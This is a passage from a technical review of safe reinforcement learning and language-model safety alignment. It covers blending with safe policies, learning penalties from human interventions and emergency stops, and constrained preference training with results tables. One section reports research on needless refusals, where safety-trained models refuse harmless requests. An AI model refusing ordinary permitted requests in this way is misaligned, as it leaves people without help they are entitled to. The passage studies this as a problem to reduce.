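where λ now stands for the safe policy's share. It is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary. A learned setting determines how early it rises. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 at the most cautious setting and practically zero at the least cautious. Blending also scales down the task policy's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the robot experiments less as danger approaches.

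The protection comes from giving the safe policy full control at the boundary, because an average of two actions isn't necessarily safe. The safe policy is a simple feedback controller. The researchers computed it in advance from an approximate model, along with a region of states in which it can keep the system.

The task policy was trained with the blend in place, so the results concern safe learning, not customising a frozen policy. The table gives the average return, followed by the number of violations during training, over five runs.

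| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no protection | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Learned correction added to the safe action | 478; 16 | −503; 48 | 0.4; 1,259 | 1,494; 523 |
| Abrupt replacement by the safe action | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 17.5; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| Smooth blend | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

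Adding the two actions offers little protection, because a large correction can cancel the safe action. The smooth blend had no violations on any task, but on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot this required the safe policy to take over well before the boundary. At the loosest setting, the blend averaged one violation per run on each of these two robots.

At a stricter setting on the quadrotor, the blend had a return of 694, compared with 23 for abrupt replacement, and neither method had any violations. On the four-legged robot, abrupt replacement had the higher return at the same setting, 1,970 compared with 1,479.

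### Why abrupt replacement can disturb learning

When a program replaces an action outright, the policy's proposal no longer affects what happens next, so small changes to it give the policy no indication of how to avoid the next intervention. The critic also can't learn which proposals were better, because many of them lead to the same result. Near the switching point, a tiny difference in the state can produce a very different action, which makes values harder to learn. If the program instead blends its action with the policy's, the proposal keeps some influence until λ reaches 1.

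Cao and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole by giving the two policies different goals. The safe policy steered the cart to the center, while the task was to balance the pole 0, 0.1 or 0.2 meters from there. With abrupt replacement and an off-center target, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply. With the blend, the safe policy's share kept falling.

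This matters only if the task policy is still learning. A frozen policy has no learning to disturb, but its abrupt changes of action may still strain a physical machine.

Both methods take far less computation than planning. The blend took about 3 to 4 milliseconds per action, roughly the same as the unprotected policy, while a method that solves an optimization problem to find the nearest safe action took 8 to 9 milliseconds. The blend also ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, where it controlled a physical cart-pole 50 times a second.

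### Handing over to a safe prior

The prior policy can also be the safe one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy that meets a cost limit but does the task poorly, and train a second policy to do better. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the learned dynamics model is uncertain.

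With high probability, the expected discounted cost provably stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the dynamics are smooth. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit because it applies only to the expected cost.

The handover to the cautious policy is abrupt, but the new policy can learn to avoid it when it would get more reward by itself. The new policy trains in simulation, where each handover ends the episode with a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to get. On a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires, with 60 decisions a second, the new policy roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

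The proof of safety doesn't depend on how the second policy was made, so a team could use a frozen task policy as the second policy. But in the two-route example, the handover rule would let that policy take L because the cautious policy could still stop there. Most episodes would then end in failure. A policy trained on the final rewards would learn that L leads to a handover worth 0 and would take the long route, which is worth 3, but that training requires the basic reward.

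## Learning the safety reward from human interventions

All the methods so far need someone to write down the add-on reward. That is easy when the behavior to penalize is touching a line, but harder when it is passing too close to a cyclist or handling a glass carelessly. People can often recognize such behavior without being able to define it. If a supervisor watches the robot and can stop it or take over, a program may be able to learn the add-on reward from those interventions.

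### Inferring a reward from corrections

*MEReQ* (2024) learns from what the supervisor does after taking over. It assumes that the supervisor's reward is r + θ·f, where r is the unknown basic reward, f is a list of measurable features, such as the car's lane or the height of the robot's tool, and θ holds the weights to be learned. It also assumes that the supervisor's corrections roughly follow the optimal soft policy for this reward.

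Learning proceeds in four steps:

1. The current policy runs under supervision, and the program records every step on which the person was in control.
2. The program runs the current policy in a simulator and measures its average features.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the supervisor's total for that feature, minus the policy's total over the same number of steps.
4. Residual Q-learning customises the prior policy for the new weights.

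Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the difference in step 3 is small, and then the next supervised run begins. Training ends when the person is in control for less than a set share of the time. The basic reward drops out of step 3 because it doesn't depend on θ, so nobody has to know or infer it.

Step 3 is the multiplier update from constrained reinforcement learning, with the supervisor's average in place of the limit. In the two-route example, if the only feature is a violation and the supervisor's own behavior breaks the rule in 10% of episodes, the learned penalty settles at 4.15, as it did for a 10% limit. A soft policy always commits a few violations, so if the supervisor never breaks the rule, the penalty keeps rising until the difference falls below the program's tolerance.

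The main comparison was with methods that infer the supervisor's whole reward, starting from either the prior policy or a random one. The supervisors were programs in two simulations. In the highway simulation, the supervisor's goal was for the car to keep to the right-hand lane. In the simulation of a robot arm pushing a wine bottle, the goal was for the arm to push near the base. The table shows how many steps of supervisor control each method needed before interventions fell to a given share of the time, with 95% confidence intervals over eight runs.

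| Task and intervention rate | MEReQ | Whole reward, from the prior policy | Whole reward, from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15% | 933 ± 97 | 1,336 ± 468 | 2,005 ± 840 |
| Highway, 10% | 1,201 ± 476 | 1,612 ± 673 | 2,871 ± 1,357 |
| Highway, 5% | 2,252 ± 408 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 4,363 ± 1,266 |
| Bottle, 15% | 2,002 ± 387 | 2,618 ± 436 | 4,419 ± 1,306 |
| Bottle, 10% | 2,213 ± 445 | 2,636 ± 468 | 4,536 ± 1,330 |
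| Bottle, 5% | 2,342 ± 424 | 2,976 ± 933 | 5,298 ± 2,000 |

MEReQ needed the fewest steps on average in every row, but its interval overlaps with that of the method that starts from the prior policy and infers the whole reward, except on highway at 5%. Some of MEReQ's bottle result comes from assuming that the supervisor approved of the early part of each stretch without an intervention. Without the samples this assumption adds, MEReQ took 3,338 steps to reach 5% on the bottle task, more than the other method's 2,976.

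In three trials per method with a human supervisor, MEReQ reached a 5% intervention rate after 654 steps of human control in the highway task and 423 with a physical robot arm. Inferring the whole reward from the prior policy took 1,270 and 564 steps, respectively. The instructions told the supervisor which preference to enforce, and in both tasks the target reward differed from the basic one by a single known feature. Learning this difference is much easier than discovering an unstated safety rule, for which someone would have to guess the relevant features in advance.

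The intervention rate and the violation rate also measure different things. The simulated supervisor in the bottle task took over both when the tool was too high, which is a safety concern, and when the bottle had stopped short of its goal.

### Using only the decision to stop

Corrections can be a poor guide to good behavior. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision shows the car how to escape danger, but the car should learn to avoid the danger in the first place. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the timing of each correction and ignores its quality. The step before each intervention gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximizes the total reward.

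This works only if the timing of the interventions depends on how bad the policy's actions are. In most of the simulations, the supervisor used a reference value function to compare the policy's action with its own, and usually intervened if the policy's was clearly worse. On a simulated walking robot, interventions by a supervisor whose own actions scored about 20 produced a policy that scored 103. The policy scored only 19 when interventions came at random times, and 34 when the supervisor judged actions with the value function of a very poor policy.

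Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a physical robot arm. After about 20 minutes of learning, the arm inserted a peg in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials.

A supervisor who intervenes whenever an action is clearly inferior reveals most of the task, since only a good policy can avoid being interrupted. Intervening only when there is danger reveals much less about the task.

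### Why avoiding stops leaves many policies open

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* makes this precise for emergency stops, where the supervisor halts the system without demonstrating a correction. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's stop rate is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the probability that the supervisor stops that action.

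The possible sets of frequencies form a many-sided solid. Because the stop rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate make up a single corner, edge or face of the solid. For example, any mixture of two policies that are never stopped is also never stopped. The lowest-rate policies form a corner if the supervisor stops every departure from one best policy, but they form a large face, containing both good and useless policies, if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action in one state.

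In the two-route example, suppose the supervisor stops the agent whenever it takes action a, which finishes by the short route and breaks the rule. The agent can avoid every stop by taking the long route, by entering the short route and giving up, or by mixing the two, so its success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Soft reinforcement learning on the stops alone favors neither route, so at a low temperature the agent takes each half the time and succeeds in 50% of episodes.

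The paper measures how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that avoid stops equally well. In the example, that difference is 3, which is the whole value of finishing by the long route.

### How the prior policy chooses among them

Residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), the paper's method, gives each stop a reward of −1 and uses this as the add-on reward in residual Q-learning. When the temperature equals the prior weight, the objective is the same as one with a KL penalty towards the prior policy. Here, a prior weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10 at a prior weight of 1, so RIFT finds the same policy as before in the two-route example, with a success rate of 95.3%.

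The paper proves that, at any positive prior weight, the optimal customised policy has a lower stop rate than the prior policy, unless the prior's rate is already the lowest possible. The prior policy has zero divergence from itself, so another policy can score higher on the combined objective only if it is stopped less often. An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't guarantee this improvement, because a large bonus makes the policy act more randomly, and the supervisor may stop random behavior more often than the prior's.

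The result assumes that training finds the exact optimum among all possible random policies. It also covers only stops, so the policy may become worse at its task.

A further theorem covers the limit as the prior weight goes to zero, provided that some policy avoids stops altogether. In this limit, the customised policy never takes an action that could lead to a stop, including any action after which a stop might become unavoidable. Among the remaining actions, it is the soft optimum for the reward log π. With no prior policy, the reward on those actions is zero everywhere, so training on stops alone gives the policy no reason to prefer finishing to giving up. In the two-route example, the prior takes the long route about 20 times as often as it gives up on the short one, so the limiting policy still succeeds in 95.3% of episodes.

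(The printed proof that the optimum is unique treats −x log x as convex, which it isn't. The conclusion still holds, because two policies with different frequencies must behave differently in some state that both of them visit.)

No rule for choosing among stop-free policies suits every true reward. If two such policies differ in how often they take some action, a true reward that only rewards or penalizes that action can make the rejected policy better. Using log π therefore assumes that the prior policy's preferences among the permitted actions reflect what people want. That assumption would be wrong if the supervisor wanted the agent to give up whenever the short route was unsafe.

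The paper also bounds the loss when log π is close to the true reward. If they differ by at most ε on every permitted action, the average reward per step is at most 2ε + log|A| below the best possible, where |A| is the number of actions. This guarantee is weak, since the second term alone is 1.6 per step with five actions. ε can also be large even for a perfect soft prior, because log π matches the reward only after adding shaping terms. In the two-route example, giving up has a basic reward of 0, but its log-probability is −5.

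A result in the appendix requires only that the supervisor would stop the current policy more often than it would stop an expert. In that case, a small enough penalty on stops moves the policy closer to the expert. The supervisor doesn't have to judge every action correctly, but the result doesn't establish how large a penalty is safe.

### Landing or staying off the ground

All the experiments used simulated supervisors. Most stopped the policy when the value of its action, according to a trained optimal policy, was more than a threshold B below that of the best available action. A supervisor with a larger B tolerates worse actions and gives less information. The prior policies imitated the optimal policy and varied in skill.

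The RLIF comparison used the same training with the prior weight set to zero. The supervisor only stopped the policy and never took over, so the setting was harder than the one where Luo and colleagues had good results.

The difference is clearest in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. In one test, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained on stops alone learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground, while RIFT avoided them and still landed.

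When the supervisor looked only at horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, because the stops didn't penalize hard landings and the prior policy wasn't good enough to prevent them.

In other tests, the supervisor also stopped some descents that the expert would have made. RIFT then learned to approach the pad more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The prior policy therefore doesn't limit RIFT to behavior someone has already demonstrated.

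RIFT also outperformed training on stops alone across several thresholds, both on Half Cheetah and on Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. On Half Cheetah, the policy trained on stops alone bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while the RIFT policy ran faster.

The prior weight didn't need careful tuning, because performance was close to the best over a range of one to two orders of magnitude. The best weight was lower when the stops were more informative. In Lunar Lander, the usual setting gave a penalty per step of 0.2 times the squared distance from the prior's usual action. Moving one control 0.5 away from that action, on a scale from −1 to 1, therefore added a penalty of 0.05, and 20 such steps added up to the penalty for one stop.

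The theory also explains why customisation barely changed the prior policy trained only on the penalty for stops. That policy's log π did not distinguish among the permitted actions. In the two-route example, such a prior succeeds in 50% of episodes, and penalising the same stops again leaves it at 50%.

### Late, false and missed stops

A person takes time to react, so the last action before a stop may not be the one that caused it. In Lunar Lander, the researchers delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. The table gives the success rates.

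| Delay (steps) | Stops alone (RLIF) | With the prior policy (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The RLIF figures up to 20 steps have 95% intervals of ±16 to ±27 points, so the differences among them mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT's steadiness is impressive, but a good prior could explain part of it, since a method that learned nothing from late stops could still do as well as the policy it started from.

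The experiments also included supervisors who made random mistakes. The first column gives the probability of a false alarm (stopping the policy when nothing is wrong) over a whole episode, or the probability of a missed stop on each step that calls for one.

| Error probability | False alarms: RLIF | False alarms: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
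| 0.2 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 95% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 91% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.98 | 43% | 78% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

False alarms are more harmful because each one ends the episode, so the program gets less data about the landing that would have followed. At a probability of 0.99, RIFT no longer has a clear advantage.

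When the supervisor misses stops at random, the main effect is a smaller average penalty. Missing 90% of them cuts the average penalty to a tenth, which is equivalent to multiplying the prior weight by ten. RIFT tolerates this for the same reason that its prior weight needs little tuning.

Real mistakes are less likely to be random. A supervisor who can't see the far side of a robot arm will miss every collision there, so those collisions get no penalty at all. Training would then not discourage them, and might even encourage them if they helped the policy avoid the stops the supervisor does make.

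### When people really intervene

All these tests depend on assumptions about when a supervisor steps in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared such assumptions with the behavior of eight people who each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The participants tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they stepped in.

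A rule based on the value of single actions, like the ones in the RLIF and RIFT simulations, predicted interventions poorly. Only 11% of the interventions it predicted happened, and it caught 45% of actual interventions. A rule based on recent progress did better, with 18% of its predictions correct and 61% of actual interventions caught.

The corrections were poor too. After a participant's action, an optimal policy would on average have needed 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. For ordinary human demonstrations, the figure was 1.9. In 30% of the corrections, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. This fits poorly with MEReQ's reward estimate, which assumes that corrections are roughly optimal, although its model allows for some random error.

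Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four participants supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. It may have succeeded earlier on a physical robot because the operator's timing happened to suit it or because the tasks were easier.

Nobody appears to have tested RIFT with human supervisors. It tolerates delayed interventions, which is encouraging because a person who waits for progress to stall will intervene well after the first bad action. But if people also stop a robot for being slow, penalizing every stop teaches it to hurry as well as to be safe, and a robot that slows down near a wine glass might learn not to slow down there. Recording the reason for each stop, for example with a separate button for danger, would let a team penalize only the safety stops.

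The participants were watching for failure and lack of progress, not danger, so safety supervisors may time their interventions differently. Someone guarding against a collision has to act before it happens and may react to a single movement, which is closer to what the simulations assumed.

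## Language models: aligning for helpfulness, then for safety

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually train it first on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to give answers that people prefer. The resulting model may be helpful but still assist with harmful requests. Making it safe while keeping it helpful has the same structure as the parking problem, with helpfulness as the basic reward.

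In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by assigning a reward r(x, y) to each response y to prompt x. People sometimes prefer harmful responses (*Suan*, 2026), so a high reward doesn't guarantee that a response is safe. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, therefore learns a separate safety score and limits its average.

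### A whole response as one action

The theory is simplest if a complete response counts as a single action. For each prompt, RLHF then looks for the model π that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ], summed over the responses y

where π_ref is the fine-tuned reference model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. This is the same maximization as for the update-only KL penalty, with r in place of the critic's value, so the optimum has the same form:

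π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### Realigning the helpful model

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, add a safety score g(x, y), which is higher for safer responses, and require its average to be at least b. With a multiplier λ on safety, the reward is r + λg, and the optimum is

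π* ∝ π_ref · exp( (r + λg)/β ) ∝ π_r · exp( g/(β/λ) )

The expression on the right has the same form as the optimum above, with π_r as the reference model, g as the reward and β/λ as the KL weight. Training the helpful model on safety alone, with a KL penalty of weight β/λ for moving away from its starting point, therefore gives the same model as training on both scores together.

This model also solves the constrained problem if λ makes its average safety exactly b. Let R(π) be the average reward minus the KL penalty, and G(π) the average safety. For any other model π′ that meets the limit,

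R(π′) ≤ R(π′) + λ( G(π′) − b ) ≤ R(π*) + λ( G(π*) − b ) = R(π*)

The middle inequality holds because π* maximizes R + λG. If the helpful model falls short of the limit, a suitable λ exists as long as some model is safer than the limit requires. Wachi and colleagues note that a model that refuses anything risky would meet this condition.

In theory, a team could train for safety first, with weight β/λ, and then for helpfulness, with weight β, and get the same result. The proof uses the identity exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), so it doesn't apply to other measures of divergence.

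Adding separately learned values failed in the two-route example because the values assumed different later choices. This problem doesn't arise with complete responses, since no choices remain. If the three paths are three complete responses, the helpful model gives them probabilities of 87.56%, 0.59% and 11.85%. Multiplying the first probability by e⁻¹⁰ and rescaling gives the third response, the long route, a probability of 95.2%, the same as under residual Q-learning.

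### What the helpful model's probabilities stand for

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues apply to language models their view that the KL penalty is an implied reward. If human writing follows a soft policy for some unknown reward r_human, and the original model has learned this policy well, then RLHF with matching temperatures maximizes r_human plus the new reward.

That is a strong assumption, and people also write harmful text, which r_human would reward. For a model that has already had helpfulness training, the formula for π_r says more:

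β log π_r = r + β log π_ref + a constant for each prompt

The implied reward is the helpfulness score plus a bonus for resembling the fine-tuned model. Safety training with a KL penalty towards π_r preserves both terms, provided the helpfulness training reached its optimum.

### Training on pairs of responses

Neither stage needs a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the difference in safety between two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂:

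g(y₁) − g(y₂) = (β/λ) · [ log( π*(y₁)/π_r(y₁) ) − log( π*(y₂)/π_r(y₂) ) ]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model until the right-hand side predicts which response people judged safer. A related method, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad. Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method, SACPO, can use either at each stage.

They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used more than 30,000 pairs of responses that people had ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for harmlessness. They kept the prompt sets separate because judging helpfulness on provocative prompts had made cautious models look more helpful than they were.

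| Training | KL weight for safety | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, same data | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only (DPO) | – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only (DPO) | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety (both DPO) | 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Same | 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Same | 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Same | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness (KTO), then safety (DPO) | 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
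| Helpfulness (DPO), then safety (KTO) | 0.025 | 47.9% | 49.1% |

At a KL weight of 0.025, safety training raised the helpful model's harmlessness win rate by 31 points and lowered its helpfulness win rate by 11. The resulting model beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Lowering the weight to 0.01 reduced helpfulness by another 6 points without improving harmlessness.

The reported spreads are mostly about a point or less, but they measure only the variation across repeated judgments by GPT-4. With 83 to 129 prompts, the choice of prompts adds 4 or 5 points of uncertainty to each win rate.

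The theorem predicts that training in either order gives the same model only if each objective's KL weight is the same in both orders. One pair of runs meets this condition, with weights of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. (The published table labels two rows 0.05, but the second must be the 0.1 run.) Training for helpfulness first gave win rates of 62.7% and 79.3%, and training for safety first gave 67.2% and 80.7%. These differences are within the uncertainty, so this pair supports the theorem.

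In other runs, training ended far from the optimum. A safety-trained model that was then trained for helpfulness at a weight of 0.01 had a helpfulness win rate of only 42.8%, below the starting model's 50%. Using KTO for the safety stage never raised harmlessness above 53%. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO doesn't suit safety training, but they have no firm explanation for either result.

### Choosing the multiplier

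The theorem assumes that λ is known. The usual Lagrangian updates would require repeatedly retraining the model and measuring its safety, and Wachi and colleagues consider this process too slow and the measurements too noisy. Instead, they train one model with a large multiplier, λ̄, and average its network weights with those of the helpful model, with a fraction q coming from the safer model.

There is a good reason to expect this to work. If averaging the weights also averaged the log-probabilities of complete responses, the merged model would be proportional to

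π_r^(1−q) · ( π_r · exp( λ̄g/β ) )^q = π_r · exp( qλ̄g/β )

which is the exact optimum for the multiplier qλ̄. A team could then try many multipliers without further training. Real networks satisfy this only approximately.

With q = 0.75, the merged model had win rates of 76.4% for helpfulness and 76.8% for harmlessness, a better balance than any single setting in the table. A simpler baseline, which merged two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety, did worse in most cases. But one baseline mixture, with win rates of 81.6% for helpfulness and 58.8% for harmlessness, beat the stepwise mixture with q = 0.25 on both measures.

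A more recent paper, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), finds the multiplier λ without training a language model. Its method scores each response as r − λc, where the cost c(x, y) is higher for more harmful responses. It uses the reference model to generate several responses to each prompt in a small set, and weights each response by exp((r − λc)/β). The weighted average cost estimates the optimal model's average cost for that λ. This estimate never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit.

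They then used this score for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, multipliers below the estimate (0.6 for Llama) led to violations of the limit, and multipliers above it reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Best-of-N gave the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall.

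All these limits apply to an average, so very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones. Training can also fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore adds a test after constrained training, which checks whether an upper confidence bound on the model's cost is within the limit. The method produced safe models with high probability in experiments on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

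### Errors in the scores and the training

Wachi and colleagues bound how far the trained model can fall short of the safety limit when the learned scores are imperfect. The bound assumes both scores are linear in a shared set of features. It grows with exp(2Γ/β), where β is the KL weight and Γ combines the errors in the two scores and in λ. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 7 when Γ is 0.1 and about 22,000 when Γ is 0.5. A small KL weight makes the model safer if the safety score is right, but it magnifies the effect of errors in the score.

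The preference data contain mistakes. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, checked the training pairs with an automatic safety classifier and removed 577 of 26,872 pairs in which the response labeled safer looked clearly less safe. Training on the remaining pairs with the same settings made the model significantly safer but generally less helpful, so it stayed on the same trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness.

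An average safety score can also hide poor results in particular categories. The group gave several safety-trained models 68 provocative prompts in each of 66 categories. The models were safer overall, but most did badly on adult content, even though the training data had about as many examples of it as of other topics. The only model that was safe in every category was a later version of Safe RLHF, and it was less helpful than the model it started from.

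The helpful model may also forget its earlier training, which can't happen in the theorem because π_r stays in the formula. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training is suboptimal, and they propose training on both objectives together. Their stages differ from SACPO's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but real two-stage training could still cause the same forgetting.

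### Needless refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests or get worse at ordinary tasks. Several papers, including *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), call this loss the alignment tax.

In theory, stepwise training shouldn't affect harmless prompts much. If all the likely responses to a prompt are equally safe, exp(λg/β) multiplies their probabilities by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A model that refuses to recommend a recipe has therefore either learned an incorrect safety score or applied a correct one too broadly.

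Tran and colleagues found evidence of this by feeding models meaningless prompts made of random tokens and comparing next-token scores before and after safety training. Openings such as "Unfortunately" and "I'm sorry" had become much more likely. The effect was stronger at lower KL weights and persisted when they removed nearly 2,000 training examples with such openings.

As a remedy, they average this shift over 500 random texts, separately for each of the first 20 positions in a response, and subtract it whenever the model writes. In their main comparison, this raised the helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high. Refusals fell more reliably than helpfulness rose, because some responses no longer opened with an apology but were still unhelpful.

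The choice of judge affects how visible this trade-off is. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was only 0.13 between scores from reward models trained specifically on each quality. A judge that barely distinguishes the two qualities can miss that a model has become safer by being less useful.

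### Safety one token at a time

A real model doesn't choose its whole response at once. To reproduce the optimum π* exactly, it must choose each token with probability proportional to

π_r(token | text so far) · E[ exp( λg/β ) ]

where E is the average over the ways π_r might finish the response after that token. Nobody can compute this average over all possible endings. As Chittepu and colleagues note, methods that steer a model token by token only approximate it.

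A common approximation is to train a safety value function V, the probability that the response will be safe if the model continues as usual, and multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ now sets the strength of the steering. This can penalize a token too heavily when the model could still recover. Suppose λ = 5 and a response will certainly be safe after one token but only half the time after another. If the aim is to make safe responses e⁵ times as likely relative to unsafe ones, the exact rule favors the safer token by a factor of about 2, while multiplying by exp(λV) favors it by a factor of about 12.

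Scoring unfinished text with a model trained on finished responses is even cruder. In the tests on Llama, two methods of this general kind did badly. A method that learned the expected future reward did best among the token-level methods, but the reward models scored all three as less helpful than the fine-tuned model.

Training programs usually estimate the KL penalty token by token from sampled responses. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds the penalty to the loss instead of the reward. If the program differentiates each token's penalty separately, the gradient leaves out the later divergence that an early token causes. The same omission made the update-only penalty fail in the two-route example.

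### Filtering unsafe tokens

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function V as a filter instead. The model proposes a token, and the program accepts it if its value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise the model proposes another, and if a whole batch fails, the program takes the token with the highest value. Accepted tokens keep their original relative probabilities. With an exact V, the filter can't make responses less safe on average, because removing the lowest-valued options never lowers the average value.

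The filter also limits how often the program interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. If the original model responds safely with probability p to every prompt, the share of safe responses affected is at most

( c/(1 − c) ) · ( (1 − p)/p )

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this is 11%. The proof uses the fact that, under the original model, the next token leaves V unchanged on average. A response that ends safely is therefore unlikely to have passed through a point where safety looked improbable. Because a learned V has errors, in practice the group chooses c using a separate set of safe responses.

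In the two-route example, the outcome depends heavily on the filter's threshold. After L, the prior policy avoids a violation only 0.67% of the time. A threshold of 1% blocks L, so the agent always takes the long route and finishes safely. At 0.5%, the filter allows L but then blocks action a, and the agent gives up in 88% of episodes. The filter was meant to prevent such needless refusals, but it causes them here by acting too late.

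The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful responses on three sets of prompts, with the exp(λV) method at a setting chosen to match the filter.

| Prompts | No steering | Multiplying by exp(λV) | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 11.5% | 7.5% |

The filter had to intervene often to achieve these gains. The thresholds allowed it to change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, respectively, and the measured rates were close to those limits. Changing a token is much milder than refusing, and in the wider comparison the filtered responses stayed closer to the original model's than those of the other methods did. At the same level of safety, they were about as helpful, and sometimes more so. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training V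 and judged the final responses, which may make every method that uses V look better than it is.

When a language model acts as an agent, treating its whole output as one action no longer works. A model that searches the web generates its queries but not the results, so it can't reweight complete sequences of queries and results as π* would require. *COMPASS* (2026) trains such agents in two stages on a mixture of usefulness and safety examples. The second stage applies DPO at the step where the agent makes its first mistake, aiming to correct that step while preserving the agent's ability to reason over many steps.
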